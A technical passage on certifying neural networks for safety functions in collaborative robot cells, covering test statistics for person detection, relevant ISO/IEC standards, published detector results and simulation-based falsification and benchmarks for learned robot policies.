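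Testers can learn more from a fixed number of trials by choosing harder ones. ISO/IEC recommends raising the share of rare, high-impact events in the test data to reflect their risk rather than their frequency. If one approach in 100 involves a crouching worker, about 300 of 30,000 ordinary approaches will include one. Even if the system detects all 300, its miss rate for crouching workers could still be as high as 1 percent. With 3,000 such approaches and no misses, that bound falls to 0.1 percent. Testers then have to weight the results by how often each situation occurs, and those frequencies are often guesses. They also can't oversample situations that they haven't thought of.

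### Adding a second network

Suppose two different networks each miss a person in one approach out of 1,000. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same person once in a million approaches. If 5 percent of each network's misses coincide, because both struggle to detect a worker in dark clothing against a dark machine, both miss the person in about one approach in 20,000.

The report proposes reducing such overlaps by using diverse teams, labelling rules, training data, computing hardware and sensors. Using different sensors is the most convincing of these measures, because the colour of a worker's overalls doesn't affect a laser or radar. Different teams may well produce models with the same blind spots if they train them on the same public image collection.

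Redundancy makes the detector more reliable, but it doesn't reduce the testing needed to demonstrate that reliability. In 300,000 test approaches, the first network would miss about 300. Even if the second network caught all of those, it might still miss up to 1 percent of such cases at 95 percent confidence, so the bound on the rate at which both miss is one in 100,000. Observing 300,000 approaches without a joint miss would give the same bound without analyzing the networks separately. To claim a lower rate, the developer has to argue from the design that the two channels can't share a cause of failure. That argument is plausible for a camera paired with a radar but weak for two networks fed by one camera.

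### Monitoring the input

Test results hold only for inputs like those in the test, so another safeguard is to stop the robot whenever the input is unfamiliar. Suppose one approach in 1,000 involves a person unlike any in the training images, such as a worker in a reflective suit, and the network misses half of these people. A monitor that recognised 99 percent of the unfamiliar scenes would reduce these misses from one in 2,000 approaches to one in 200,000. That rate is still 50 times the limit of 10⁻⁷ per approach, and it doesn't include misses in familiar scenes.

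Building such a monitor is hard. ISO/IEC warns that simple bounds on the input are unlikely to reveal gaps in the training data when the input has many dimensions, as an image does. The network's own confidence isn't a reliable signal, because classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence. False alarms are also a practical limit, since a monitor that checks ten images a second and wrongly rejects one in 10,000 stops the arm about every 17 minutes.

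Even an imperfect monitor can help detect slow changes in the input. Winter light, a replacement camera or new workwear can move the input away from the test data over weeks, and the operator would see more images being rejected before the detector's results became meaningless.

### Using fleet data

A thousand robots that each work 4,000 hours a year accumulate three million hours in nine months. Fleet data therefore seem a natural source of evidence, and IEC 61508 already allows an argument from operating history, called "proven in use".

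Operating hours count as evidence only if the robots run the same version of the network in similar surroundings and somebody notices every dangerous failure. If a detector misses a worker who then walks away unharmed, the failure won't appear in an accident log. The evidence is also available only after the robots have started work, so it can't support their first approval.

Developers can work around the last two problems by running the network in the background while a certified laser scanner still stops the arm. Software records every person the scanner detects but the network misses. However, the scanner covers only a flat plane, often near the floor, so this comparison can't show whether the network would detect a hand reaching over the table, and the need to detect such hands is probably why the customer wanted cameras.

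### Asking less of the network

The integrator can also lower the reliability target by making a missed detection less harmful. If force limits ensure that a person the network misses suffers at most a minor bruise, ISO 13849 requires PL b instead of PL d when exposure is frequent and the person has some chance of escape. PL b allows up to 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour, and demonstrating this takes 300,000 hours without a failure. But the arm then has to stay at speeds at which contact is safe, so the network reduces the number of bumps without letting the arm go faster.

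### Criticism from functional safety

Ladkin, a specialist in the safety of critical systems, objects to the foundations of TR 5469. As he reads it, the report describes AI as a store of knowledge (the "model") that ordinary software (the "algorithm") consults for predictions. A network that controls a machine instead turns sensor data into commands, and a wrong command can cause harm directly. He concludes that TR 5469 doesn't adequately address adaptive controllers such as the neural network that adjusted the flight controls of an experimental NASA fighter jet.

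Ladkin quotes wording that differs from the published text, which defines "AI model" and places the learned knowledge in the model's parameters. That weakens his complaint about undefined terms, although "algorithm" is still undefined. The point about controllers matters more for cobots, since a VLA is much more like the jet's network than a knowledge store. But Ladkin also argues that safety functions for such a controller have to come between it and the actuators, and the report's supervision pattern puts conventional limits there. Ladkin and the report therefore disagree more about the theory than about a cell in which a separate controller enforces the limits.

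His doubts about black-box software are harder to answer because they concern networks inside the safety function. He suggests judging a model by whether its answers match reality and whether it can justify them with a chain of reasoning. A people detector may well give accurate answers, but it usually can't justify them. He also cites research showing that the order of a network's training data can change its decisions. Two developers with the same images and code could therefore end up with detectors that miss different people, which is hard to reconcile with a standard built on traceable design.

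### The standards in preparation

ISO and IEC are turning the report into a technical specification, TS 22440, which, unlike the report, can contain requirements. In May 2024 they replaced the single project with three parts. Part 1 contains the requirements, for use alongside the existing functional safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body DIN. Part 2 gives guidance, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, and part 3 contains examples of application. The three uses of AI are the same as in the report.

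The comment period on ISO/IEC's committee draft of part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, and the project was still at the committee draft stage in May. A committee draft normally goes through another ballot before publication, so developers can use it to see where part 3 is heading but can't yet claim conformity.

IEC 61508 is closer to a new edition. The International Electrotechnical Commission registered the final text of part 3, on software, in June 2026, and voting on the final drafts of parts 1 and 7 closed on 13 November. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the whole edition. IEC's listed changes include a clearer distinction between the SIL a function requires and the systematic capability its software has achieved. IEC has also revised the annex on proven in use, which is relevant to the fleet-data argument.

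The new part 3 also has a separate annex on "data driven systems", but it may not help developers of neural networks much. The standard has used that term for conventional software configured by tables of data, and IEC's list of changes doesn't mention machine learning. For a network inside a safety function, the developer and the assessor still have to agree case by case on the methods that fill the gaps.

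## Certifying deep-learning detection of people

Detecting people is the safety function that developers most want to give to a neural network, because everything else in speed and separation monitoring (SSM) depends on it. In a cell that uses power and force limiting (PFL), the arm touches a worker at a speed the integrator has already assessed, but in an SSM cell it may hit an undetected worker at 2.0 m/s. For the earlier example of an arm with 20 kg of moving parts and a 2 kg workpiece, a chest impact at that speed would reach about 960 N, more than three times the permitted 280 N.

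A learned policy makes a missed detection more dangerous. If a program keeps the arm on the left of a bench, a worker the sensor misses on the right is in little danger. A policy can move the arm anywhere in the permitted envelope, so the sensor has to work equally well all around it. The worst-case stop zone is also larger, so more trolleys and vehicles enter it and stop the arm. Owners therefore want a sensor that can tell a person from a trolley.

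### What certified sensors detect

A safety laser scanner sweeps a beam across a flat plane and signals a stop when anything enters its zone, whether a leg or a cardboard box. This makes it easier to certify, because an unfamiliar object still stops the arm. However, it can't detect people above or below its plane, according to All About Industries' *Sonair unveils world's first safety-certified 3D ultrasonic sensor for robots*.

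Certified sensors that monitor a volume now exist. Sonair's ADAR One is an ultrasonic sensor certified for SIL 2 and PL d applications, according to New Equipment Digest's *Sonair's ADAR One Becomes First 3D Sensor Certified for Human-Robot Safety*. The safeVisionary2, from the sensor maker Sick, is a time-of-flight camera, which measures distance by how long light takes to return. It is rated PL c, one grade below the usual robot target, according to Drives & Controls' *First 3D ToF camera opens up a new dimension in safety*. Veo Robotics' FreeMove combines several time-of-flight cameras, each with two sensors that check each other. Bermuth, Poeppel and Reif's *KoARob* describes FreeMove as safety-certified too, so the ADAR One can be the first only in a narrower category, such as ultrasonic sensors.

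FreeMove sorts the space into background, robot and everything else, and treats everything else as a possible person. Radar can work similarly, and it also works through dust, darkness and smoke. AI CERTs describes a system from Algorized and the robot maker KUKA in which a learned model classifies radar echoes as human, robot or static object. The SIL 2 certificate that AI CERTs mentions is for the system's Texas Instruments radar module and does not make the classification SIL 2.

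### What a network would add

*Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl et al., 2026) gives a typical reason for using a neural network to detect people. In its example, driverless vehicles bring goods to a fixed robot arm. The arm should stop when a person approaches, but both machines should carry on when a vehicle approaches, because a collision between them would injure nobody. A laser scanner would stop the arm in both cases.

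A network can also locate parts of the body. Bermuth's group at the University of Augsburg built a cell in which a large industrial arm lifts returned parcels onto a table for a worker to inspect. Their software locates 13 points on the body, including wrists, ankles and head, and stops the arm at a greater distance from the head than from the hands. Depth cameras alone can't tell a head from a hand, since they detect only that something is there.

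By Zanella and colleagues' figures, a Panda arm is allowed to touch a free hand at about 13 times the speed allowed for a face. A system that could reliably tell the two apart would let the arm work close to a worker's hands without slowing to the limit for the face.

### Missed people and confident errors

Kurzidem's group found three kinds of situation in which its detectors missed people. A box that someone is carrying may hide most of their body from the camera. Someone crouching to tie a shoe looks unlike the upright people who fill most training sets. A fire-protection suit can change a person's appearance so much that the network no longer recognises them as a person. These situations are a problem for a cobot cell because workers crouch, lean and carry things when they load the machine or retrieve a dropped part.

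With several cameras, people are less likely to be hidden from view, but the cameras have to record at the same moment. Bermuth's group could only use the latest image from each camera, so the images could be from different moments. If a hand moves at 2 m/s and two images are taken 100 ms apart, the hand moves 20 cm between them, and software that combines the two views may place it in the wrong spot.

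Simple tuning also cannot fix some misses. A detector gives each candidate person a score, and the software ignores scores below a threshold. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 recovers a worker who scored 0.3 but causes more false alarms. The detector still misses a hooded worker who scored 0.01, or one whom the network labels as a vehicle with a score of 0.98.

Kurzidem's group added conventional motion detection as a fallback, so that a person the network fails to recognise still triggers a stop by moving. Both the network and the fallback could miss a worker who crouches almost motionless. The fallback must also ignore driverless vehicles, or it would stop the arm every time one arrived. If it used the network's labels to identify those vehicles, it would also ignore a person mislabelled as one.

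### What a certifier needs

A certifier first needs a written operating domain, which lists the conditions in which the detector must work. Kurzidem's group recorded each condition with its limits and assumptions. The entry for human movement gives 1.6 m/s for walking, 2.0 m/s for arms and legs, and 2.0 m/s² for acceleration. In half a second, a hand moving at 2.0 m/s travels 1.0 m, while a person walking at 1.6 m/s travels 0.8 m, so the separation distance must be 20 cm longer wherever a hand could be ahead of the body.

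The domain also determines which images the developer has to collect and which conditions the owner has to guarantee. If it excludes fire-protection suits, someone has to keep people in such suits out of the cell. Bermuth's group sees this as an advantage of factories, where the owner can control clothing and the integrator can fix the lighting and add cameras.

Within that domain, the developer has to show how often the system fails to stop the arm when somebody approaches. For PL d at ten approaches an hour, the target is at most one failure in ten million approaches.

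The evidence should also cover latency, because a late detection can be as harmful as a missed one. Bermuth's three detectors process between 6.2 and 22.7 sets of images a second on a powerful graphics card, so a person walks between 7 and 26 cm while the software processes one set. An earlier research system that Bermuth's group cites had a delay of about 0.8 s, during which a person walks 1.28 m. The separation formula must use the longest delay that can occur, not an average.

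Faults are harder to detect in a camera than in a switch, because a frozen image of an empty cell looks normal. Bermuth's software stops the arm if position updates cease, but the group estimates that its system detects fewer than 60 percent of dangerous faults, the lowest grade in ISO 13849. In NVIDIA's Outside-In Safety Blueprint, software for monitoring people with building cameras, one component discards late messages. This is a sensible check, but it is safe only if a missing message also leads to a safe state. Otherwise, a late report that somebody has entered would be lost.

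### The standards for protective sensing

IEC 61496 is the usual standard for protective sensors such as light curtains and laser scanners. It works well when a test laboratory can represent a person with test pieces of stated size and reflectivity. Cameras need additional rules, and some are in IEC TS 61496-4-3 (IEC, 2022), a specification for protective equipment that uses stereo vision to detect people or parts of their bodies. It covers only that technique, so it doesn't settle how to assess a neural network trained to recognize people.

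IEC TS 62998-1 (IEC, 2019), a specification for safety-related sensors that protect people, fits a learned detector better. It applies where product standards such as IEC 61496 lack the necessary provisions, and its scope, according to the standards catalogue GlobalSpec, includes telling people from other objects. It defines performance classes that correspond to PL and SIL. It also treats combined sensors as one system with its own detection capability, limits of use and response time, which is useful when a neural network and a conventional sensor work together. A companion part (IEC, 2023) covers sensor technologies, algorithms and interference from surrounding objects.

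IEC TS 62998-1 does not address the "proven in use" argument that IEC 61508 allows, so a developer gets no credit under it for the operating history of its fleet. Under the specification, it is also still difficult to show that a trained network is free enough of systematic errors. iTeh Standards' *Varnost strojev* (2026), a catalogue entry for a draft European version, indicates that the specification is being turned into a full standard with requirements for systematic capability.

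### Why frame accuracy is the wrong measure

Developers usually report how well a detector does on individual images, or frames, which rewards it for easy ones. Suppose a worker stands in clear view for an hour (108,000 frames at 30 a second), then reaches towards the arm for two seconds (60 frames). A detector that finds the standing worker every time but misses the whole reach is right in 99.94 percent of frames, even though it missed the worker during the only period when detection mattered. Kurzidem's group also warns against mean average precision, a common score that summarises missed objects and false alarms over a test set, because a high value can hide systematic errors.

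The group's own result shows how misleading a frame-level figure can be. Its test set contained 2,520 frames with 7,532 people, and the detector missed 1,897 of them, or about 25 percent. The group had chosen difficult scenes, so the rate in an ordinary shift would probably be much lower. It then asked how many consecutive frames the software would have to combine to reach PL b, which allows fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour. If one detection in any of nine frames is enough to stop the arm, the chance of missing a person in all nine is

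$$0.2518^{9}\approx 4\times10^{-6}<10^{-5}.$$

This compares a probability per sequence with a rate per hour. At ten approaches an hour, the result is 4 × 10⁻⁵ an hour, which is four times the limit, and the software would need eleven frames to meet it. Eleven frames at 30 a second take 0.37 s. A person walks 0.59 m in that time, and the separation distance has to include that.

The calculation also multiplies the miss rate by itself, which is valid only if successive misses are independent. Kurzidem's group states this condition, but its own examples do not meet it. A worker tying a shoe in one frame is still tying it a thirtieth of a second later, so the network receives nearly the same image.

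Two detectors can each miss 1 percent of people in single frames but differ in how those misses are distributed. One misses people at random. The other misses every frame in one approach out of 1,000, because the person is crouching or wearing an unusual suit, and its remaining misses are random.

| Frames combined | Approaches missed, independent misses | Approaches missed, one in 1,000 always missed |
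|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 |
| 9 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 1,000 |

A frame-level test can't distinguish the two detectors. At ten approaches an hour, the second fails to detect a worker about once in 100 hours, which is 10,000 times the PL d limit, and combining more frames doesn't help. A useful test therefore scores whole approaches, and counts one as detected only if the stop signal comes while the arm still has room to stop. It also needs many different people, postures and routes, because a thousand recordings of one worker walking upright are little evidence that the detector will recognize one who is crouching.

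### Results measured near robots

Bermuth's group reports the strongest detection results, on 1,100 labelled images of ten people working beside the arm. The group uses three networks with different designs, so that one might detect a person another misses.

| Detector | People found within 500 mm | Joints found within 500 mm | Predictions that matched nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| VoxelKeypointFusion | 99.6% | 99.4% | 0.0% |
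| PlaneSweepPosePlus | 99.3% | 99.2% | 0.7% |
| SimpleDepthPose | 100% | 97.9% | 11.1% |

None of the three networks located every joint, so the group combined them. One method stopped the arm whenever the networks disagreed, which happened in 21 percent of the images. The other treated a position as occupied if any network proposed it, so the arm kept moving but avoided some places where nobody was. With the second method, every joint lay within 0.30 m of a proposed position.

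The group concludes that the system detected all people and joints "with 100% reliability" over the short test. However, the group chose 0.30 m because it was just large enough to cover every joint in those same images, so the perfect score follows from that choice. A fair test would fix the distance first and then use new recordings. The test also included only ten people. Even if the system worked perfectly for all ten, it could still fail for up to 26 percent of other people at 95 percent confidence.

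The group doesn't claim certification. It places the system in Category B, the ISO 13849 structure without redundancy, partly because the results of the three networks merge into one channel. It proposes a longer trial to show at least three years between dangerous failures. Three years between failures equals a rate of 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ an hour, which is 38 times the PL d limit. The measure is also a poor fit for a network's systematic misses, because ISO 13849 uses it for hardware that fails at random.

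Other published figures are worse. Bermuth's group cites a system combining several kinds of camera, including thermal ones, that missed at least 4 percent of people. The system in the 2022 paper *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* detected 91.5 percent of people in its danger zone. These figures come from different robot cells and use different definitions, so they can't be used to rank the systems, but all the miss rates are many orders of magnitude above one in ten million approaches.

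### Vision-language models as collision monitors

In *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration*, Wang, Xu and Huang (May 2026) tested whether GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 could watch a robot and warn of a collision. They simulated 2,940 episodes of a mobile robot sharing a home with a person. The simulator recorded every contact, so no human had to judge what had happened. Each model received three moments from a clip. One task was to decide whether the robot was safe, touching the surroundings or touching a person, and the other was to decide whether a collision was about to happen.

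The best Macro-F1 score on either task was 56 percent, compared with 74 percent for a human expert. Macro-F1 averages performance over the three answers and penalises both misses and false alarms. Averaged over models and inputs, the models recognised only 39 percent of clips in which the robot was already touching a person, and 57 percent of those in which contact was imminent. Near misses also caused many false alarms. GPT-5.5 raised a false alarm in 77 percent of near misses when given ordinary colour images from cameras on the robot and on the person's head.

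An overhead map of the scene cut GPT-5.5's false alarms on near misses to 34 percent but made the models much worse at recognising contact that had already begun. Adding depth images didn't reliably help. The human's errors suggest that some contacts leave no visible trace, so a better model with the same cameras might still miss them.

The clips of imminent contact with a person were taken from 0.17 to 0.67 s before the touch. An arm that takes 0.1 s to react and 0.4 s to stop needs 0.5 s, so many correct warnings would have come too late even if the model had answered instantly. The robot and setting differ from those in a cobot cell, and newer models may score higher, but a monitor that misses four in ten imminent contacts can't perform a safety function and could at most provide an extra warning.

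### Setting zones from recorded positions

A network can make SSM more productive without detecting people in real time. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026) describes such a method. A depth camera records where workers and passers-by move over several shifts, and software replays those movements against a few possible stop zones. A laser scanner still protects people, and the camera is not connected to the safety circuit.

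A large zone lets the arm run fast but brings more stops, and a small one does the reverse. For each zone, the software estimates the time lost per hour, and it picks the zone with the smallest loss $L$:

$$L = n\,t + p\,\frac{v_0-v}{v_0}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of stops an hour that the zone would have caused, $t$ is the time lost per stop, $v$ is the speed the zone permits, $v_0$ is the arm's normal speed, and $p$ converts the reduction in speed into lost time. For example, suppose each stop takes 10 s and $p$ is 900 s an hour. A large zone that causes 30 stops an hour and permits full speed loses 300 s an hour. A small zone that causes 10 stops an hour and permits 80 percent of full speed loses 100 + 180 = 280 s, so it is slightly better.

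In one of two working factory cells, the method shortened the separation distance from 1.744 to 1.435 m. Assuming illustrative values of 0.1 s for reaction time, 2.5 m/s² for braking and 0.30 m for the margins, that would lower the permitted speed from about 1.29 to 1.03 m/s. Productivity nevertheless rose by an average of 9 percent across the two cells. The paper omits the detailed data because of confidentiality agreements, so outsiders cannot check the gain.

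The method suits a learned policy because a safety engineer reviews every proposed zone, and the separation formula still assumes that a person walks at 1.6 m/s. If the network misses half the passers-by, or a new task changes where workers stand, the chosen zone may be unproductive, but it is no less safe. But Bajrami's group found no customers beyond the two partners, partly because firms were reluctant to reopen a risk assessment that had already passed.

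### Certified products and announcements

Vendors' announcements make it hard to tell a certified sensor from a learned detector that might one day be certified. Mantis Robotics' *MR-1 Robot Arm Now Certified to ISO 10218 and ISO 13849* (2026) announced in February that the testing company SGS Fimko had certified the MR-1, a fast arm with a 5 kg payload, and that all the arm's safety functions reach PL d. The company advertises "Physical AI", but it describes the arm's built-in sensing as "range-based object detection". That description fits a device that measures distance to any object, and the company doesn't claim that a network recognises people. The certificate covers ISO 10218-1, the part of the standard for the robot alone, so an integrator still has to assess the cell.

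A learned detector does seem to have been certified at a lower level, SIL 1, which allows up to ten times as many dangerous failures as SIL 2. Invanta's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) announced a SIL 1 certified camera sensor that uses AI to detect people near machinery and stop the machines. The announcement is the company's own, and a buyer would need to see the certificate and its conditions. If those hold up, certifiers do not reject learned person detection outright.

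NVIDIA's Outside-In Safety Blueprint is open-source software for developers to adapt. Cameras around a building feed a neural network that tracks people and vehicles. Another component checks for blocked cameras, lost connections and unfamiliar images, and a small program on the computer's isolated safety processor decides whether to stop or slow the robot. TÜV Rheinland inspected the safety concept for one example, automated trailer loading. This inspection is an early step and doesn't certify a product.

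FORT Robotics, which makes safety controls for mobile machines, built a demonstration using the blueprint and building-mounted cameras. The company calls the result "safety-certifiable" (FORT Robotics, 2026), meaning it has not yet been certified.

Agility Robotics is further along with a product but not with approval. Its *Built for the Real World* says that every Digit humanoid deployed so far works behind physical barriers, and that the fifth generation will detect people using an onboard NVIDIA IGX Thor computer. The company unveiled that robot, Digit 5, in September 2026. techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage* reports that a separate safety controller makes it stop or sit down if someone comes too close, that the CE mark is expected but not yet granted, and that early access is due in the first half of 2027. In TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare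 gli urti*, Agility's chief technology officer says only that the robot uses several types of vision-based sensor and that the computer is part of a safety case the company is still building.

| Product or project | Sensing | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mantis MR-1 | Distance to any object, from sensors in the arm | Certified, PL d |
| Sonair ADAR One | Ultrasound, any object in a volume | Certified, SIL 2 and PL d |
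| Sick safeVisionary2 | Time-of-flight camera, any object in a volume | Certified, PL c |
| Invanta camera | AI detection of people | SIL 1, by the company's account |
| NVIDIA Outside-In Safety | AI with building cameras | One safety concept inspected |
| FORT Robotics | The NVIDIA blueprint with building cameras | Demonstration |
| Agility Digit 5 | AI with several vision-based sensors on the robot | Certification pending |

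### Three ways to use the network

An integrator can rely on the network alone to detect people, use it only to make the robot more cautious, or run it in parallel with a certified sensor. Suppose a certified sensor misses one approach in ten million and a network misses one in 1,000.

| Arrangement | Approaches missed |
|---|---|
| Network alone | 1 in 1,000 |
| Certified sensor stops the arm, network may only slow or stop it earlier | At most 1 in 10 million |
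| Both cover the same space, either can stop the arm | At most 1 in 10 million |
| Both cover the same space, network can overrule the sensor's stop | About 1 in 1,000 |

A network that detects people on its own must meet the full safety target, and no published result for detection near a robot comes close. Relying on the network alone is reasonable only where power and force limiting (PFL) keeps contact harmless, so that a lower performance level is enough.

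A detection network needs no safety claim if it can only make the robot more cautious, for example by slowing the arm when a worker's head comes near or keeping the arm out of a space where somebody usually stands. Bermuth et al. suggest using a network this way on an arm that already limits contact force. The drawback is that the network can never speed the arm up or let it keep moving when a driverless vehicle comes near, which was the reason for wanting the network.

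A network running in parallel with a scanner can extend coverage, for example to a hand reaching over the table above the scanner's plane. But the scanner cannot detect that hand, so the figures for a network alone apply. A certified 3D sensor would cover the same space without needing to recognise a hand.

Telling people from objects improves productivity only if the network can overrule the certified safety sensors. In NVIDIA's trailer example, a forklift's own safety sensors register the trailer's walls and cargo as obstacles, so the system mutes the sensors while the forklift is inside and the cameras detect nobody in the loading area. If the network misses a worker on the way in, the muted sensors cannot catch the error. The network is therefore part of the safety function, at the most demanding usage level in ISO/IEC's scheme, even though the forklift still has a certified sensor.

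Factories already solve a simpler version of this problem without AI. They briefly mute a light curtain while a pallet passes, using conventional sensors arranged so that a person walking through is unlikely to trigger them in the same way. An integrator whose robot arm keeps stopping for driverless vehicles can try a similar arrangement, in which a safety-rated signal from the vehicle marks its position and the scanner still stops the arm for everything else.

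## Searching for dangerous behaviour in simulation

Falsification is an automated search for a situation in which a system breaks a stated safety requirement, so the engineer studies the worst run instead of the average one. It addresses two problems with the usual way of testing a policy, in which developers run a task many times and count how often it ends in the right state. First, a run counts as a success if a bracket lands in the tray, even if the arm hit a fixture with 300 N on the way. Second, most trials do not include a worker who reaches in at the wrong moment, which is when an unfenced cell is most dangerous.

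### How the search works

The engineer starts with a requirement that software can check, for example that the force on a hand under the gripper never exceeds 140 N, the limit for a clamped hand. The engineer then lists what may vary, such as where the hand is, when it arrives and how heavy the part in the gripper is. A simulator runs one combination $\theta$ of these values at a time, and the software calculates how close the run came to a violation:

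$$\rho(\theta)=\min_t\big(F_{\max}-F(t,\theta)\big),$$

where $F(t,\theta)$ is the simulated force at time $t$ and $F_{\max}$ is the limit for the body region struck. A run that peaks at 90 N has a margin of 50 N. A run that peaks at 150 N has a margin of −10 N and breaks the requirement. An optimiser uses the scores so far to choose the next combination, until it finds a violation or has used up its budget of runs.

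This margin gives the optimiser little to work with, because in most runs nobody touches the arm. The margin is then 140 N whether the hand passed 5 cm or 5 m away. *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation* (Huck, Ledermann and Kröger, 2021) therefore uses a risk score that also depends on distance:

$$r=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } v_R<v_{\text{crit}}\\ e^{-d} & \text{if } v_R\ge v_{\text{crit}} \text{ and } d>0\\ 1+F_c/F_{\max} & \text{if } v_R\ge v_{\text{crit}} \text{ and } d=0\end{cases}$$

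Here $v_R$ is the robot's speed, $d$ its distance from the worker and $F_c$ the estimated collision force. With distances in metres, a fast arm scores 0.37 at 1 m from the worker and 0.90 at 10 cm. A 98 N contact with a trapped hand scores 1.7. The optimiser can therefore first bring the worker and the arm together and then increase the collision force.

The paper gives 0.25 m/s as a typical value for $v_{\text{crit}}$, the speed below which the risk counts as zero. That is too high for a PFL cell. The speed limit for a UR10e that could clamp a hand is 0.13 m/s, so the search would ignore every harmful clamping contact between 0.13 and 0.25 m/s. An integrator should set $v_{\text{crit}}$ below the lowest permitted speed in the cell.

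Optimisers differ in how they choose the next run. Random search does not use the scores. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to them and tries combinations where the model predicts high risk or is very uncertain. It needs few runs, so it suits slow simulators. Tree search builds a sequence of worker actions one at a time and returns more often to early actions that led to danger. In reinforcement learning, a network learns to steer the simulated worker into dangerous situations. Huck and colleagues mention a 2021 master's thesis from Chalmers University of Technology that tested robot safety systems this way.

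### Simulated workers who provoke hazards

Engineers had applied such searches mainly to autonomous vehicles and aircraft before Huck's group at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology applied them to robot cells. In *Simulation-based Testing for Early Safety-Validation of Robot Systems* (Huck, Ledermann and Kröger, 2020), an optimiser generated high-risk behaviour for a human model in a simulated industrial cell.

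The group then ran a harder test of the method in *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (Huck, Ledermann and Kröger, 2021). Colleagues who had not worked on the method designed six simulated cells, each with one deliberate safety flaw. The simulated worker could combine six walking motions with six upper-body postures, giving 36 actions. Each run consisted of eight actions of 0.2 s, so there were about 2.8 trillion possible sequences. At every step, the software also checked whether the worker's arm could reach the robot around any barrier.

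| Cell | Flaw | Runs needed, tree search | Runs needed, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence with a feed opening | The robot's path comes within reach of the opening | 16 | 37 |
| Sensor mat in front of an open cell | A worker can walk around the mat and reach behind the fence | 132 | 203 |
| Scanner that slows the arm at a table | The reduced speed is safe for arms but not for the head, which the robot can reach | 83 | 116 |
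| Light curtain | At one point on its path, the arm sticks out and cannot slow down in time | 15 | 29 |
| Two robots with separate scanners | Entering one zone leaves the other robot running within reach | 69 | 174 |
| Heavy workpiece | The speed limit was set for an empty gripper | 25 | 71 |

The figures are averages over ten searches of up to 320 runs. Tree search missed the flaw in one of 60 searches, and random search missed it in seven. Tree search's one miss occurred in the cell with the sensor mat, where the search kept returning to a collision too gentle to count as unsafe.

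The light-curtain and heavy-workpiece flaws would be worse with a learned policy, which might extend the arm or pick up a heavier part at any time.

The later of the group's 2021 papers searches for mistakes in a workflow where a worker carries parts from a storage station to a robot and a driverless vehicle takes the finished parts away. The correct sequence has six steps, each one of four actions (walk, pick up, wait, put down), so there are 4⁶ = 4,096 possible sequences. Removing the impossible ones, such as those where the worker puts down a part before picking one up, leaves 266. Each sequence also has three adjustable values: the worker's walking speed and the two coordinates of the spot where the worker places the part.

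The software first simulates the sequences with normal values, starting with those that contain the fewest mistakes. It then adjusts the three values in the riskiest sequences to raise the risk, using the Nelder-Mead method, which needs only each run's risk score. The group had again built in flaws and counted a sequence as hazardous if a contact exceeded 70 percent of the force limit.

With a budget of 500 runs, this guided search found an average of 34 hazardous sequences, compared with 26.7 for random search. With 300 runs, it found 16.9, compared with 17.2 for random search. The results probably differed between the two budgets because the group reserved up to 60 percent of the runs for the first pass. A budget of 500 runs covered all 266 sequences and left 234 runs for adjustment, whereas 300 runs covered only 180 sequences and left 120. Even with 300 runs, the hazards found by the guided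 search were somewhat more likely to happen, because they required an average of 2.6 mistakes by the worker, compared with 3.0 for random search.

### Adapting the search to a learned policy

Huck's group assumes that the robot always reacts the same way to the same worker behaviour, because industrial robots usually run a fixed program. Many learned policies draw their actions at random, so one run per scene isn't enough. If a scene leads to a violation in one run out of 20, a single run will miss it 95 percent of the time, and the engineer needs 59 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. The engineer can also record the random seed of each run. Without it, replaying a failure and finding its cause may be impossible.

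The things that vary also include the layout of the bench, the lighting, the camera position and the wording of the instruction. Wording is hard for an optimiser to search because phrases don't fall on a numerical scale, so the engineer has to supply a list of them, which a language model can help write.

The integrator also has to decide whether to simulate the safety layer. Searching with the policy alone shows which situations make it dangerous and how often it would trigger protective stops. Adding the safety layer shows what can still go wrong when the speed limits and scanner zones work. A third option is to leave out the policy and let the optimiser control the worker and move the arm in any way the safety layer permits. Any violation this search finds is a gap in the envelope of permitted motion, whichever policy the customer installs. This option fits the envelope assessment best,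 but it can also find contacts that no policy would cause.

### Generated scenes and reworded instructions

Benchmarks for VLAs don't usually use an optimiser, but they supply the generated scenes and checkable requirements that a search needs. *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 7,603 generated scenes with 953 objects and 462 combinations of a simulated human hand and an object. Any safety violation ends the run and counts as a failure. The group first trained eight VLAs on up to 19,664 collision-free demonstrations.

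The best policy, π0.5, completed 51.3 percent of runs in which it had to move around unfamiliar objects held in unfamiliar hand postures, and collided in 10.0 percent. A conventional motion planner that knew all the positions exactly completed 87.0 percent without a collision. When trained on 50 demonstrations per task instead of 500, π0.5 collided in 12.7 percent of runs, so ten times as much data reduced collisions by only about a fifth. In most failures the arm did not collide with anything, but stopped, swung back and forth until time ran out, or reached for the wrong object.

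Rewording the instruction hurt some models far more than others. In tasks with a human partner, success fell from 88.7 to 83.3 percent for π0.5 and from 44.0 to 22.0 percent for UniVLA. These figures don't show whether the additional failures were dangerous. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), which covers 66 basic scenarios in 13 hazard categories, found that changes to the scene or its appearance reduced safety far more than ordinary rewording did. Similarly, Cui's group found that rearranging the objects on a table barely lowered π0.5's success rate, from 58.0 to 56.3 percent, but raised its collision rate from 2.7 to 6.3 percent.

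### The gap between finishing a task and finishing it safely

*SafeVLA-Bench* measures this gap on two existing sets of simulated tasks, LIBERO (tabletop) and RoboCasa-365 (kitchen). It leaves the tasks unchanged and checks recorded runs against up to eight requirements. For example, contact with furniture must stay below 200 N, the arm may not push a bystander object more than 5 mm, and a held object may not tilt more than 15 degrees unless the task requires it. Each requirement is a formula that returns a margin, as in falsification.

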